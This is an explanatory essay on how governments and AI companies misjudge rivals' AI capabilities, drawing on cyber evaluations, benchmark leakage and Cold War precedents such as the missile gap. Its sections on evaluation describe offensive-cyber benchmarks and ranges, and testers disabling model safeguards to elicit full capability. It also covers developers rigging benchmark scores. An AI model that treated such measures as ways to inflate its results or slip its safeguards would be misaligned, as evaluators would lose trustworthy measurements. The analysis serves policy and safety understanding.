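# Overestimating a rival's AI capabilities and its effect on AI races

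## What does it mean to overestimate a rival's AI?

AI companies and governments set their pace partly by what they think their competitors can do, and they sometimes overestimate them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, and presented it as equal to American systems and cheaper. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that his company would "pull up some releases", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek 'impressive'* (2025). In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the excitement had led people to overestimate R1, and that within two weeks American developers were clearly still ahead.

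It is uncertain how much R1 hurried OpenAI. BGR's *Forget DeepSeek AI, When Is ChatGPT O3-Mini Coming Out?* pointed out that OpenAI had already said in December that its next reasoning model could come out by the end of January. Altman's post doesn't prove that he overrated R1 either, since he praised it mainly for its price and promised "much better models". Investors are more likely to have overrated it. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) recorded falls in some technology and energy shares after the announcement. Because people held different beliefs about the same model, any claim of overestimation has to specify which person or organisation made the mistake.

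### Actual and apparent capability

Actual capability is what a developer's best system, released or not, can do when someone competent uses it. Apparent capability is what a rival believes that system can do, based on announcements, public tests, rumours and intelligence. The rival overestimates the system when its apparent capability is higher than its actual capability.

Testers often express such differences in months. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, and by its own figures V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, including some that are not public, and placed V4 level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. A competitor who trusted DeepSeek's figures would have thought V4 six months more advanced than CAISI did. CAISI's figure is also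 an estimate, because nobody observes capability directly.

Observers can also underestimate a rival's AI, and a single release can reveal both errors. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Axios' headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), was too strong at least for hacking. Six days later, British and American government testers placed K3 well below the leading American models at hacking in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Yet Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had not expected a Chinese model to approach the best American ones for another six months.

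A government can be uncertain about a rival's AI without overestimating it. Suppose it thinks the rival is between two and ten months behind, with six as its best guess, and the truth is six. By contrast, a government that is certain the gap is two months when it is eight overestimates its rival badly. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty in which states miscalculate because they cannot tell what their rivals can do or intend. A cautious government may also adopt a planning estimate, meaning that it deliberately prepares for a stronger rival than its best guess suggests. From outside, this looks just like overestimation. But proof that the rival is six months behind would not surprise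 a government that believed so all along, and might not change its plans.

Misjudging a rival's intentions is a separate mistake from overestimating its AI. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as systems that make it easier to find and "weaponize" software flaws, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Government tests support his claim about what the systems can do. Chen also warned that "hostile forces" might use AI against China's political system, but capability tests can't show whether he is right about those forces' intentions.

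Finally, someone can overrate AI in general while judging the rival correctly. James Fearon argues in the RAND collection that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most kinds of valuable work, would not let a state disarm a nuclear power in a first strike. A government that believed otherwise might still know exactly how advanced its rival's AI was. It would overrate its own future systems as much as the rival's, so its estimate of the capability gap between leader and follower would not change. The danger can still be similar. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, observes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, and fear of an impossible weapon could still provoke a preventive attack.

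### Offensive cyber ability and how testers measure it

A dual-use capability can be used for attack as well as for defence or civilian work. Finding flaws in software is the standard example, because the engineer who repairs a flaw and the intruder who exploits it both have to find it first. The skill also overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which every AI company wants to improve, so a developer can gain offensive ability without intending to. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models advanced from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it wrote, as quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other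 AI models could be next* (2026).

Biology is also dual-use, but Mowshowitz found no standard biological testing of open-weight models. There is a good deal of published evidence on cyber capabilities, partly because it is easy to check whether an attack worked.

The simplest kind of test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and its score depends on the level it reaches. The lower levels include making the program crash. At higher levels, the model reads and writes the computer's memory at will, and at the top level it runs any code it likes, which lets an attacker take over the target. AISI has its own set of short tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight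 Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 of them. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 usually need ten years or more in the field.

Short tasks don't test whether a model can string many steps together. Testers measure this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and works alone. No one defends the network, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers have made sure that a successful attack is possible. A model that completes the range can probably attack a small, badly protected business, but the result doesn't show whether it could attack a well-defended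 one.

Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. They can allow more attempts, supply better tools, let the model reason at greater length or remove obstacles such as safeguards. AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on American models for their joint tests, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers asked again. But AISI did not specially tune the open-weight models, and says its results therefore probably understate their capabilities slightly. Moonshot ran all of K3's published benchmarks at maximum effort, which may make it look stronger relative to models that others ran at lower settings.

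To turn scores into a lag in months, testers find an older leading model with about the same score and count the time between the two releases. The lag varies with the test. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched an American model that was four months older on AISI's short tasks, and one that was nearly seven months older on The Last Ones. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because AISI has few ranges, and because a model may fail by losing track of a long plan even if it is able to hack. CAISI also combines results into a single scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead should solve it about 91% of the time.

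### The two rivalries in late 2026

One rivalry is between companies, mainly in the United States, where no lead had lasted long. In British tests in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 passed only about half. By September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released newer models that outranked K3, which fell from third in the world in July to ninth, according to ABC News.

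In the other rivalry, between the United States and China, the American lead was real but short. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026) put GLM-5.2's overall ability close to that of a model OpenAI had released six months earlier. At the end of the year, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found the gap broadly unchanged. Moonshot's October model performed about as well as an Anthropic model from June on three new, harder ranges. Because AI improved faster in 2026 than the year before, the difference in ability may have grown even though the gap in months held steady. These comparisons also leave out internal models, which a developer has built and may use but has not released.

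Some of China's progress may depend on American models. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026) reported that White House officials accused Moonshot of building its K3 model by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the officials are right, K3's performance is a poor guide to what Moonshot could do without American models to train on.

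### "Race" and "arms race"

Officials routinely call competition in AI a race. The White House opens *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* by saying that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. When Kimi K3 appeared, Trump's adviser David Sacks called it an example of "how you lose the AI race" (Constantin 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). In the loosest sense, a race needs only competitors who want to be first and adjust their pace to one another.

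An arms race is a narrower concept, and Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that AI had produced one. He used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires two or more nations to raise military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace meant growth above 10% a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5%. American defence spending on AI research was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre preferred to call the situation a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. His case on spending would now need newer figures, but his other point holds up better. Even without an arms race, the perception of one could lead militaries to field AI systems before testing them properly.

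Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and reject the term "race". They argue that AI competition has no finish line. Knowledge also leaks, so a leader who speeds up tends to speed up its followers too. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had R1 ready four months later. They add that talk of a race can be self-fulfilling, as each side sees the other's investment as a threat.

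Self-improving AI is the hardest case for people who think AI leads are brief and worth little, since a small lead could then grow until nobody could catch up. They reply that research usually brings diminishing returns and that the supply of chips and electricity will limit progress. If they are right, a country that misjudges its rival by six months has mostly wasted effort, but if a lead can become permanent, the same mistake could be ruinous, whether it overestimated or underestimated the rival.

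### Speed and safety

Testing a model and fixing the problems found take time. A developer in a hurry can shorten both, or move staff and computing power from safety work to making the next model stronger. Believing that a rival is close makes delay look riskier, but it doesn't reduce the danger from a badly tested system. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has openly concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Arbel and Tokson), where alignment means getting a system to do what people intend.

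Scharre illustrates the danger of rushing with the V-22, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, not a foreign competitor, so the case shows the harm haste can do but not how often rivalry causes it.

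Analysts disagree about whether a slower race is always safer. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage warns of accidents, misuse and war, and says competition is already leading AI companies to cut corners. Kreps replies, in effect, that a faster and more open race would shorten the period in which states misread each other. Speed may also help defenders. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the strongest systems before attackers get similar ones without safeguards. If the leader slows down and its followers don't, defenders lose some of that time.

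## Why are a rival's AI capabilities hard to judge?

During the Cold War, each superpower could photograph the other's missile silos and airfields from above, but AI offers much less to photograph. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. They fear that two governments could each enter a war expecting to win, which would mean that at least one had underestimated the other. The same lack of information can lead a government to underestimate a rival by counting only its released models, or to overestimate it by assuming the worst about what it has hidden.

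### Counting chips and buildings

A trained model is a set of files, so outsiders mostly look at the chips, data centres and electricity used to make one. Satellites can detect a data centre under construction, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the images probably can't show whether it will run AI, and it may be hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings. Outsiders can therefore underestimate a rival by missing a site, or overestimate it by mistaking an ordinary data centre for an AI one.

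*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for sites large and visible enough to confirm from public sources. Governments can also use informants and sales records, which might let them trace most chips to their owners. Even so, the paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 large data centres worldwide, with only 70% confidence.

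Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would leave room for error, because some developers get more out of their chips than others. Eric Drexler points out in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (AI Prospects) that new algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. Anyone who judges by hardware will therefore underestimate an efficient rival and overestimate a wasteful one. In June 2026, the head of a security company told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that China lacked the advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model. A month later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 took third place in the world rankings.

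### Hidden models

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). During those months, anyone who judged the company by its products underestimated it. Such long periods of internal use may become more common. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers were asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them, partly so that competitors couldn't distil the originals. Other interviewees expected the news to get out anyway, because insiders leak and companies like to boast, but those boasts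 may exaggerate what the models can do.

Hidden models also distort the lag that testers calculate from release dates. Suppose an American company keeps a model internal for six months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matches it four months after that release with a model it releases immediately. The release dates are four months apart, but the real gap is ten months. If the Chinese company also holds models back, the error shrinks and may reverse. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief in 2026 that, because some Chinese models are not public, the gap "may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest".

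A government can also misjudge the gap because it doesn't know what its own country can do. Drexler notes that internal secrecy keeps policy analysts from learning everything their own country knows. An American official who has never heard of an American company's internal model will think China is closer to the US than it is, even with perfect intelligence about China.

### Scores and demonstrations

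Developers advertise their models with benchmark scores, which they can raise without making the models more capable. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) compares this to rigging an election in which the test datasets are voters and the models are candidates. In this analogy, a developer who trains on a test dataset is buying its vote. The paper links the temptation to money, because higher-ranked models tend to win more commercial users.

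*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured how leaked benchmark questions affect the scores of four base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers showed each model some examples from a benchmark and let it continue writing. Some models produced other questions from the same benchmark, with the answer options and answers, that they had not been shown. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked example wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost 1.5 points on average and Hy3-preview-Base 1.3, but MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 and ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base 16.6.

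That method is strict, because a model might have solved some leaked questions without remembering them, but it also misses any leak that the model doesn't reproduce. The results show that a reader who trusts public scores will overestimate some developers much more than others. They don't show that Chinese scores are more inflated than American ones, because all four models are Chinese and outsiders can't run the same check on the closed base models of American companies. CAISI's use of private tests may be one reason it rated DeepSeek's V4 lower than DeepSeek did.

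Developers also choose what to show. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which quotes him, also describes how OpenAI promoted its o3 model in December 2024 with a score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. OpenAI had paid for the test's creation, kept the partnership secret until the announcement, and promised only verbally not to train on the questions. This doesn't prove that o3's score was false, but outsiders had less reason to trust it than they knew. Even accurate results can mislead if a company publishes only its ten best out of a thousand.

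Some states bluff about their AI. A nuclear test gives other countries something to measure, but a government can announce an AI weapon without proving much. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) adds that past claims about AI have hidden how much of the work humans did. Bluffs and sales pitches make a rival look stronger, but a state that fears sanctions or a hostile reaction has reason to look weaker than it is. Even good espionage may not reveal a rival's true capabilities, because a rival that knows about the spying can plant false documents.

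### Threat inflation

Decision-makers get estimates of a rival from people who may gain from making it look frightening. Political scientists call the resulting exaggeration threat inflation. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* defines it as speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger, and stresses that the speaker need not lie. Its example is someone who warns a skier on a beginners' slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling true stories from the Canadian Rockies, without mentioning how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

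It is hard to separate this from ordinary caution. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, proposes four signs, any of which is enough:

- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts find plausible
- worst-case claims about many facts that have little to do with one another
- a double standard that favours alarming intelligence over reassuring intelligence
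- circular reasoning

Kaufmann finds all four in the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had banned weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions. Critics had most of the information they needed to refute the claims, but the administration chose which intelligence to publish, and the president's word carried more weight than theirs. He blames senior officials for the exaggeration and largely clears the intelligence agencies.

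Experts disagree so much about AI that it is hard to tell when an official is exaggerating a rival's capabilities. The Cipher Brief reports that some assessments put China three to six months behind the United States, while Epoch AI puts the gap at about seven months. Trump's adviser David Sacks put it at six to nine. An official who says "three months" is therefore giving an alarming estimate, but one within the range of serious opinion. It would be stronger evidence of exaggeration if the same official always chose the most frightening figure, whether the subject was chips, talent or hacking.

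The Cato chapter explains why such claims often go unchallenged. Military agencies gain a lot when a threat looks large, while each taxpayer loses only a little and has no reason to investigate. Few people outside government could check anyway, because surveillance is expensive. Sometimes groups with competing interests correct the record. If the army exaggerates an enemy to get more soldiers, the air force may object to protect its own budget, and exporters may play down a threat that would shut them out of a market. In AI, a company seeking lighter regulation can point to China's progress, while a chipmaker that wants to sell there has an incentive to play that progress down. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government project to build AGI keep its intelligence on rivals separate from the teams building the system, because those teams could use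 exaggerated reports to justify going faster.

Analysts have their own reasons to overestimate a rival. They are investigated when they miss the warning of a successful attack, but seldom when they fear a rival who never appears. Training may also matter. Robert Jervis describes an experiment in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) in which advanced police students saw more violence in a set of pictures than beginners did. He adds that nobody could say which group was more accurate.

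Scholars disagree about how much overestimation is honest error. The Cato chapter argues that scholars blame misperception too readily, partly because the usual remedy, better intelligence, threatens no powerful institution. If deliberate exaggeration is the larger problem, better tests of Chinese models will help less, because officials can still publicise only the results that suit them. But AI capabilities are uncertain enough to cause large errors even when no one exaggerates deliberately.

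### Jervis and the spiral model

The standard account of how states misjudge each other comes from the political scientist Jervis and begins with the security dilemma. No world government can enforce promises, so even a state that is content with what it has must worry that a peaceful neighbour will change its intentions or its leaders. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

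In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility. One arms to protect itself and assumes the other knows it means no harm, so when the other arms in response, it sees aggression. It then arms further, and the other side draws the same conclusion about it. The competing deterrence model starts from the opposite mistake, in which an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight. A government has to know which situation it is in, because threats worsen a spiral and concessions encourage an aggressor. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) therefore treats the argument between the two camps as mainly a dispute about what a particular rival wants.

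Jervis believes that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but he supports this with examples and reasons, not a count. He also warns that growing tension doesn't prove anyone has made a mistake. The United States and Japan grew steadily more hostile in the 1930s because their goals really were incompatible. Stephen Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never specified what a spiral consists of. Van Evera applies the word to any self-reinforcing conflict, including cases where a state knows that its protective measures will threaten others and takes them anyway.

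All this concerns hostility, which Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, treats separately from strength. People have both overestimated and underestimated military strength. Jervis cites the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who found that wars often begin with too much military optimism, which usually involves underrating the enemy. Before the Second World War, observers greatly overestimated what bombing could do, yet few expected Germany to defeat France so quickly.

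If one AI company speeds up because it overestimates another, the other may notice the faster releases and speed up too. This spiral would work a little differently from one based on fear of hostility, because faster research makes a company more capable, while arming doesn't necessarily make a peaceful state hostile. By the time anyone checks the original estimate, the rival may be as strong as the first company had feared.

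Another of Jervis's hypotheses, which bears more directly on strength, is that people tend to see a rival as more centralised and coordinated than it is, because they see its finished policies and not the bargaining behind them. He notes that Democrats and Republicans in the House of Representatives each thought the other party was more disciplined. The Cipher Brief says that China "can put its tech sector to work for its military tomorrow", whereas the United States must first pass a bill. China's government does have unusual power over its companies, but an analyst who assumes that those companies pool their chips, staff and models without difficulty will overestimate them.

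### Preparing for a stronger rival than expected

Leaders can have good reasons to set a planning estimate above their best guess. Jervis observed in 1968 that leaders who overestimate hostility would not necessarily benefit from correcting the error, because they have to weigh how much harm each mistake would do as well as how likely it is. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence, similarly argued that if the United States was in doubt about Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms, because it would only have wasted money if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful.

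The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a government loses four units for every month by which it underestimates a rival, and one unit for every month by which it overestimates it. It starts with a low planning estimate and considers raising it slightly. If the rival is stronger than the estimate, each extra month saves four units, and if the rival is weaker, each extra month costs one. Raising the estimate therefore pays as long as

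4 × (chance that the rival is stronger) > 1 × (chance that the rival is weaker).

Suppose that underestimating a rival does four times as much harm as overestimating it by the same amount. The government's best planning estimate is then the 80th percentile of the strengths it thinks possible. At that point, the chance that the rival is stronger than the estimate is 20%, and raising the estimate further would be expected to do as much harm as good. For other levels of harm, the percentile is the harm from underestimating divided by the sum of the harms from underestimating and overestimating, which here is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%.

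Suppose the government believes that the rival's lag is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12 months, so its best guess is 6 months. A shorter lag means a stronger rival, so the 80th percentile of strength is a lag of 2.4 months, with a fifth of the range below it. If the government plans for 2.4 months, its average loss is 4.8 units, compared with 7.5 if it plans for its best guess and 6 if it plans for no lag at all.

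The rival can reason in the same way. If it believes that it trails by between 0 and 12 months and faces the same costs, it will plan for a leader who is 9.6 months ahead. Each side then prepares for a stronger opponent than it expects, although neither has overestimated the other and their shared best guess of a 6-month gap may be right.

Passing the figure on without an explanation can lead to overestimation. A minister who receives only the 2.4-month figure may mistake it for the best guess. If the minister then assumes a range of 0 to 4.8 months and adds the same safety margin, the government will plan for a rival about one month behind.

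The answer depends on the four-to-one ratio. Perle counted only wasted money as the harm from overestimating a rival, but a buildup can also alarm a peaceful rival, and in AI a rushed developer may release a dangerous system. If overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, the government should plan for 6 months, but if overestimating is four times as harmful, it should plan for 9.6 months.

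The ratio also varies with how vulnerable a state is. Jervis notes that after the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had revealed itself, but Austria had strong neighbours and could not. A government that thinks a small lead in AI could become permanent is in Austria's position. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001), he accepts that leaders in such a position can be wrong without being unreasonable, because the evidence is ambiguous and failing to recognise a hostile rival would be dangerous.

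### Why observers underestimate rivals

Secrecy can hide an ability completely. American investigators discovered in 2023 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, had been inside critical infrastructure for years. Contempt for a rival also makes its abilities harder to judge. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in June 2026 that China might well have very good private models, and that it was "arrogant and foolish" of Americans to assume that theirs were the best.

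Such attitudes can persist despite evidence against them. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), Jervis draws on a finding from psychology that people are slow to change their image of others, even when new information contradicts it. He was writing about reputations for resolve, and admitted that his predictions still lacked evidence. If the finding also holds for technical ability, a country known for copying will look weak for some time after it has begun to innovate, and a rival known for brilliance would keep that reputation for some time after it stopped deserving it.

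Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its model can do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies may test internal systems less thoroughly than the ones they release, and may discover abilities only as staff use the systems. In that case, even a spy who had read every document in the company would underestimate the model.

Weak elicitation also leads outside testers to underestimate a model. AISI believes that its results are only slightly too low, but a government preparing an attack could build better tools around one model and spend far more effort on it than a tester with dozens to examine. The security company Aisle said in June that its system of AI agents was already beating Anthropic's Mythos in several tests. If tools make that much difference, testing a model without them will miss part of what a rival can do.

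Test results also go out of date quickly. When the gap between rivals is only a few months, a three-month-old assessment could be off by about half the gap. Kimi K3 surprised even Dario Amodei, who follows the field closely. Drexler adds that sudden jumps in ability become more likely as AI does more of AI research.

Organisations with a stake in old threats can exaggerate them and delay the response to new ones. The Cato chapter argues that agencies and contractors keep promoting the dangers they were set up to fight, while no established organisation's budget depends on a new one. By that logic, a government would tend to underestimate a rival's AI at first, and to overestimate it once enough agencies and companies depended on the threat.

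## Did rivals overestimate each other in earlier technology races?

Governments have started or expanded several large technology programmes because they feared a rival's programme, and some of those fears proved false. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022), an essay for people who work on AI, describes two American cases, the atomic bomb and the long-range missile. Belfield calls them "mistaken sprints". He argues that in both, capable and well-meaning people rushed to build a dangerous weapon because they thought a totalitarian enemy was ahead, when the enemy had decided not to compete. The closest precedent is from the 1980s, when the United States and Britain launched AI programmes in response to a Japanese one, because the technology they feared was AI itself.

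### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Physicists who had fled Europe for the United States, such as Leo Szilárd, saw no reason why Germany should lose this lead. Szilárd was not enthusiastic about atomic weapons, and had kept his idea of a nuclear chain reaction secret for six years after thinking of it in 1933. But in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to support atomic research, and in October 1941 Roosevelt approved the programme that became the Manhattan Project. At its peak it cost 0.4% of American GDP.

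Germany considered a similar effort and decided against it in June 1942. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, which was too long to affect the war. The arms industry also needed the workers and raw materials elsewhere. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction six months later, in Chicago, so they did most of their work after Germany had dropped out.

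Before mid-1942, American scientists were mainly uncertain about Germany's progress towards an atomic bomb, and had good reason to be. Many of them overestimated it later, when they still believed they were racing Hitler. Some learned the truth in late 1944. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, resigned after a British colleague told him that there was no German programme to deter. In November, an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed how little the Germans had achieved.

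Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for this reason. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving, although a reader of Belfield's essay points out that the others had access to the same information. In 1985 Rotblat recalled that some had stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some because they feared for their careers.

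The news about Germany changed the purpose of the Manhattan Project but didn't slow it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two in August on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme either. In July, Szilárd and about 70 other scientists had signed a petition recalling that they had meant the bomb as a defence against the Nazis. They asked that the United States use it only if Japan had refused to surrender and President Truman himself had made the decision. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

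Belfield thinks that the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since any government would have struggled to find the money in peacetime. That is a guess, but the project clearly helped the Soviet Union, which used stolen American secrets to build its own bomb by 1949. It is less clear that accurate intelligence about Germany would have stopped the Americans in 1942, because even if a spy had reported that Hitler had turned the bomb down, he could still have changed his mind.

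### The missile gap

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can carry a nuclear warhead from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, and in the 1950s no defence could stop one. The Soviet Union announced its first successful test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

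The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. This was a bluff. The first Soviet model was enormous and ran on fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so the government had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one. CIA analysts had little new evidence of their own, yet that June they wrote a paper that accepted mass production as a fact. The episode comes from Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (2011), a declassified CIA history, which also compares the agencies' forecasts of February 1960 with the numbers that later analysis established:

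| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Air Force forecast | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

Analysts had noticed that the evidence didn't fit the estimates. A panel of missile experts had expected the Soviets to carry out 30 to 40 tests by the summer of 1959, but the Soviets had carried out only 25. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. One CIA analyst calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody could find any sign of them. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The Air Force concluded that the missiles were in the rest of the country, and the CIA agreed that the failure to find them didn't prove there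 were none.

The estimates also matched the interests of those who made them. A large Soviet force would justify thousands of Air Force missiles, while a small one would leave more money for the Army and Navy. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes Air Force intelligence officers who claimed that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries. The Army and Navy made the lowest estimates, which were the closest to the truth, but few officials took them seriously. The head of naval intelligence had little credibility because he had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

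Even careful analysts went wrong when they saw only one set of estimates. Strategists at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had read estimates of 500 Soviet missiles. To be safe, they checked whether their conclusions still held if the Soviets attacked with only 150 or 250. They didn't know that some agencies expected as few as 50, because contractors stopped receiving the agencies' joint estimates after 1958 and RAND got its numbers from the Air Force.

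President Eisenhower was more sceptical, because he had seen a similar alarm before. In the mid-1950s the agencies had predicted hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, partly by assuming that the Soviets would open another factory. The Soviets never opened it, and they built only 93 of the bomber in question. But Eisenhower couldn't rebut the missile gap in public without revealing the U-2 flights, as the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* explains. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election. It is unclear whether he believed in it, but Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told him the truth until he was president.

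Satellite photographs and a spy corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles. In August 1960 a single American satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel working for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. That summer's satellite photographs showed that many suspected sites held no ICBMs and others were still under construction. On 21 September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), though the Air Force dissented with an estimate of about 50.

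Writers often give the true balance as 40 American ICBMs to 4 Soviet ones. The American number is about right, since the Pentagon counted 42 in mid-1961. Belfield, relying on the memoirs of the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, attributes the Soviet number to the 1961 estimate, but the declassified text gives 10 to 25. The figure of four comes from later analysis, so even the 1961 estimate, which corrected earlier ones, was slightly too high. The same estimate confirmed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Europe, so America's allies there had good reason to worry.

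### Why the United States still built 1,000 missiles

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, sent the president his plans for nuclear forces two days after the corrected estimate, according to the date on the National Security Archive's copy of *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961). He recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a new type of ICBM, by 1967. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers that year, as McNamara's *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) confirms.

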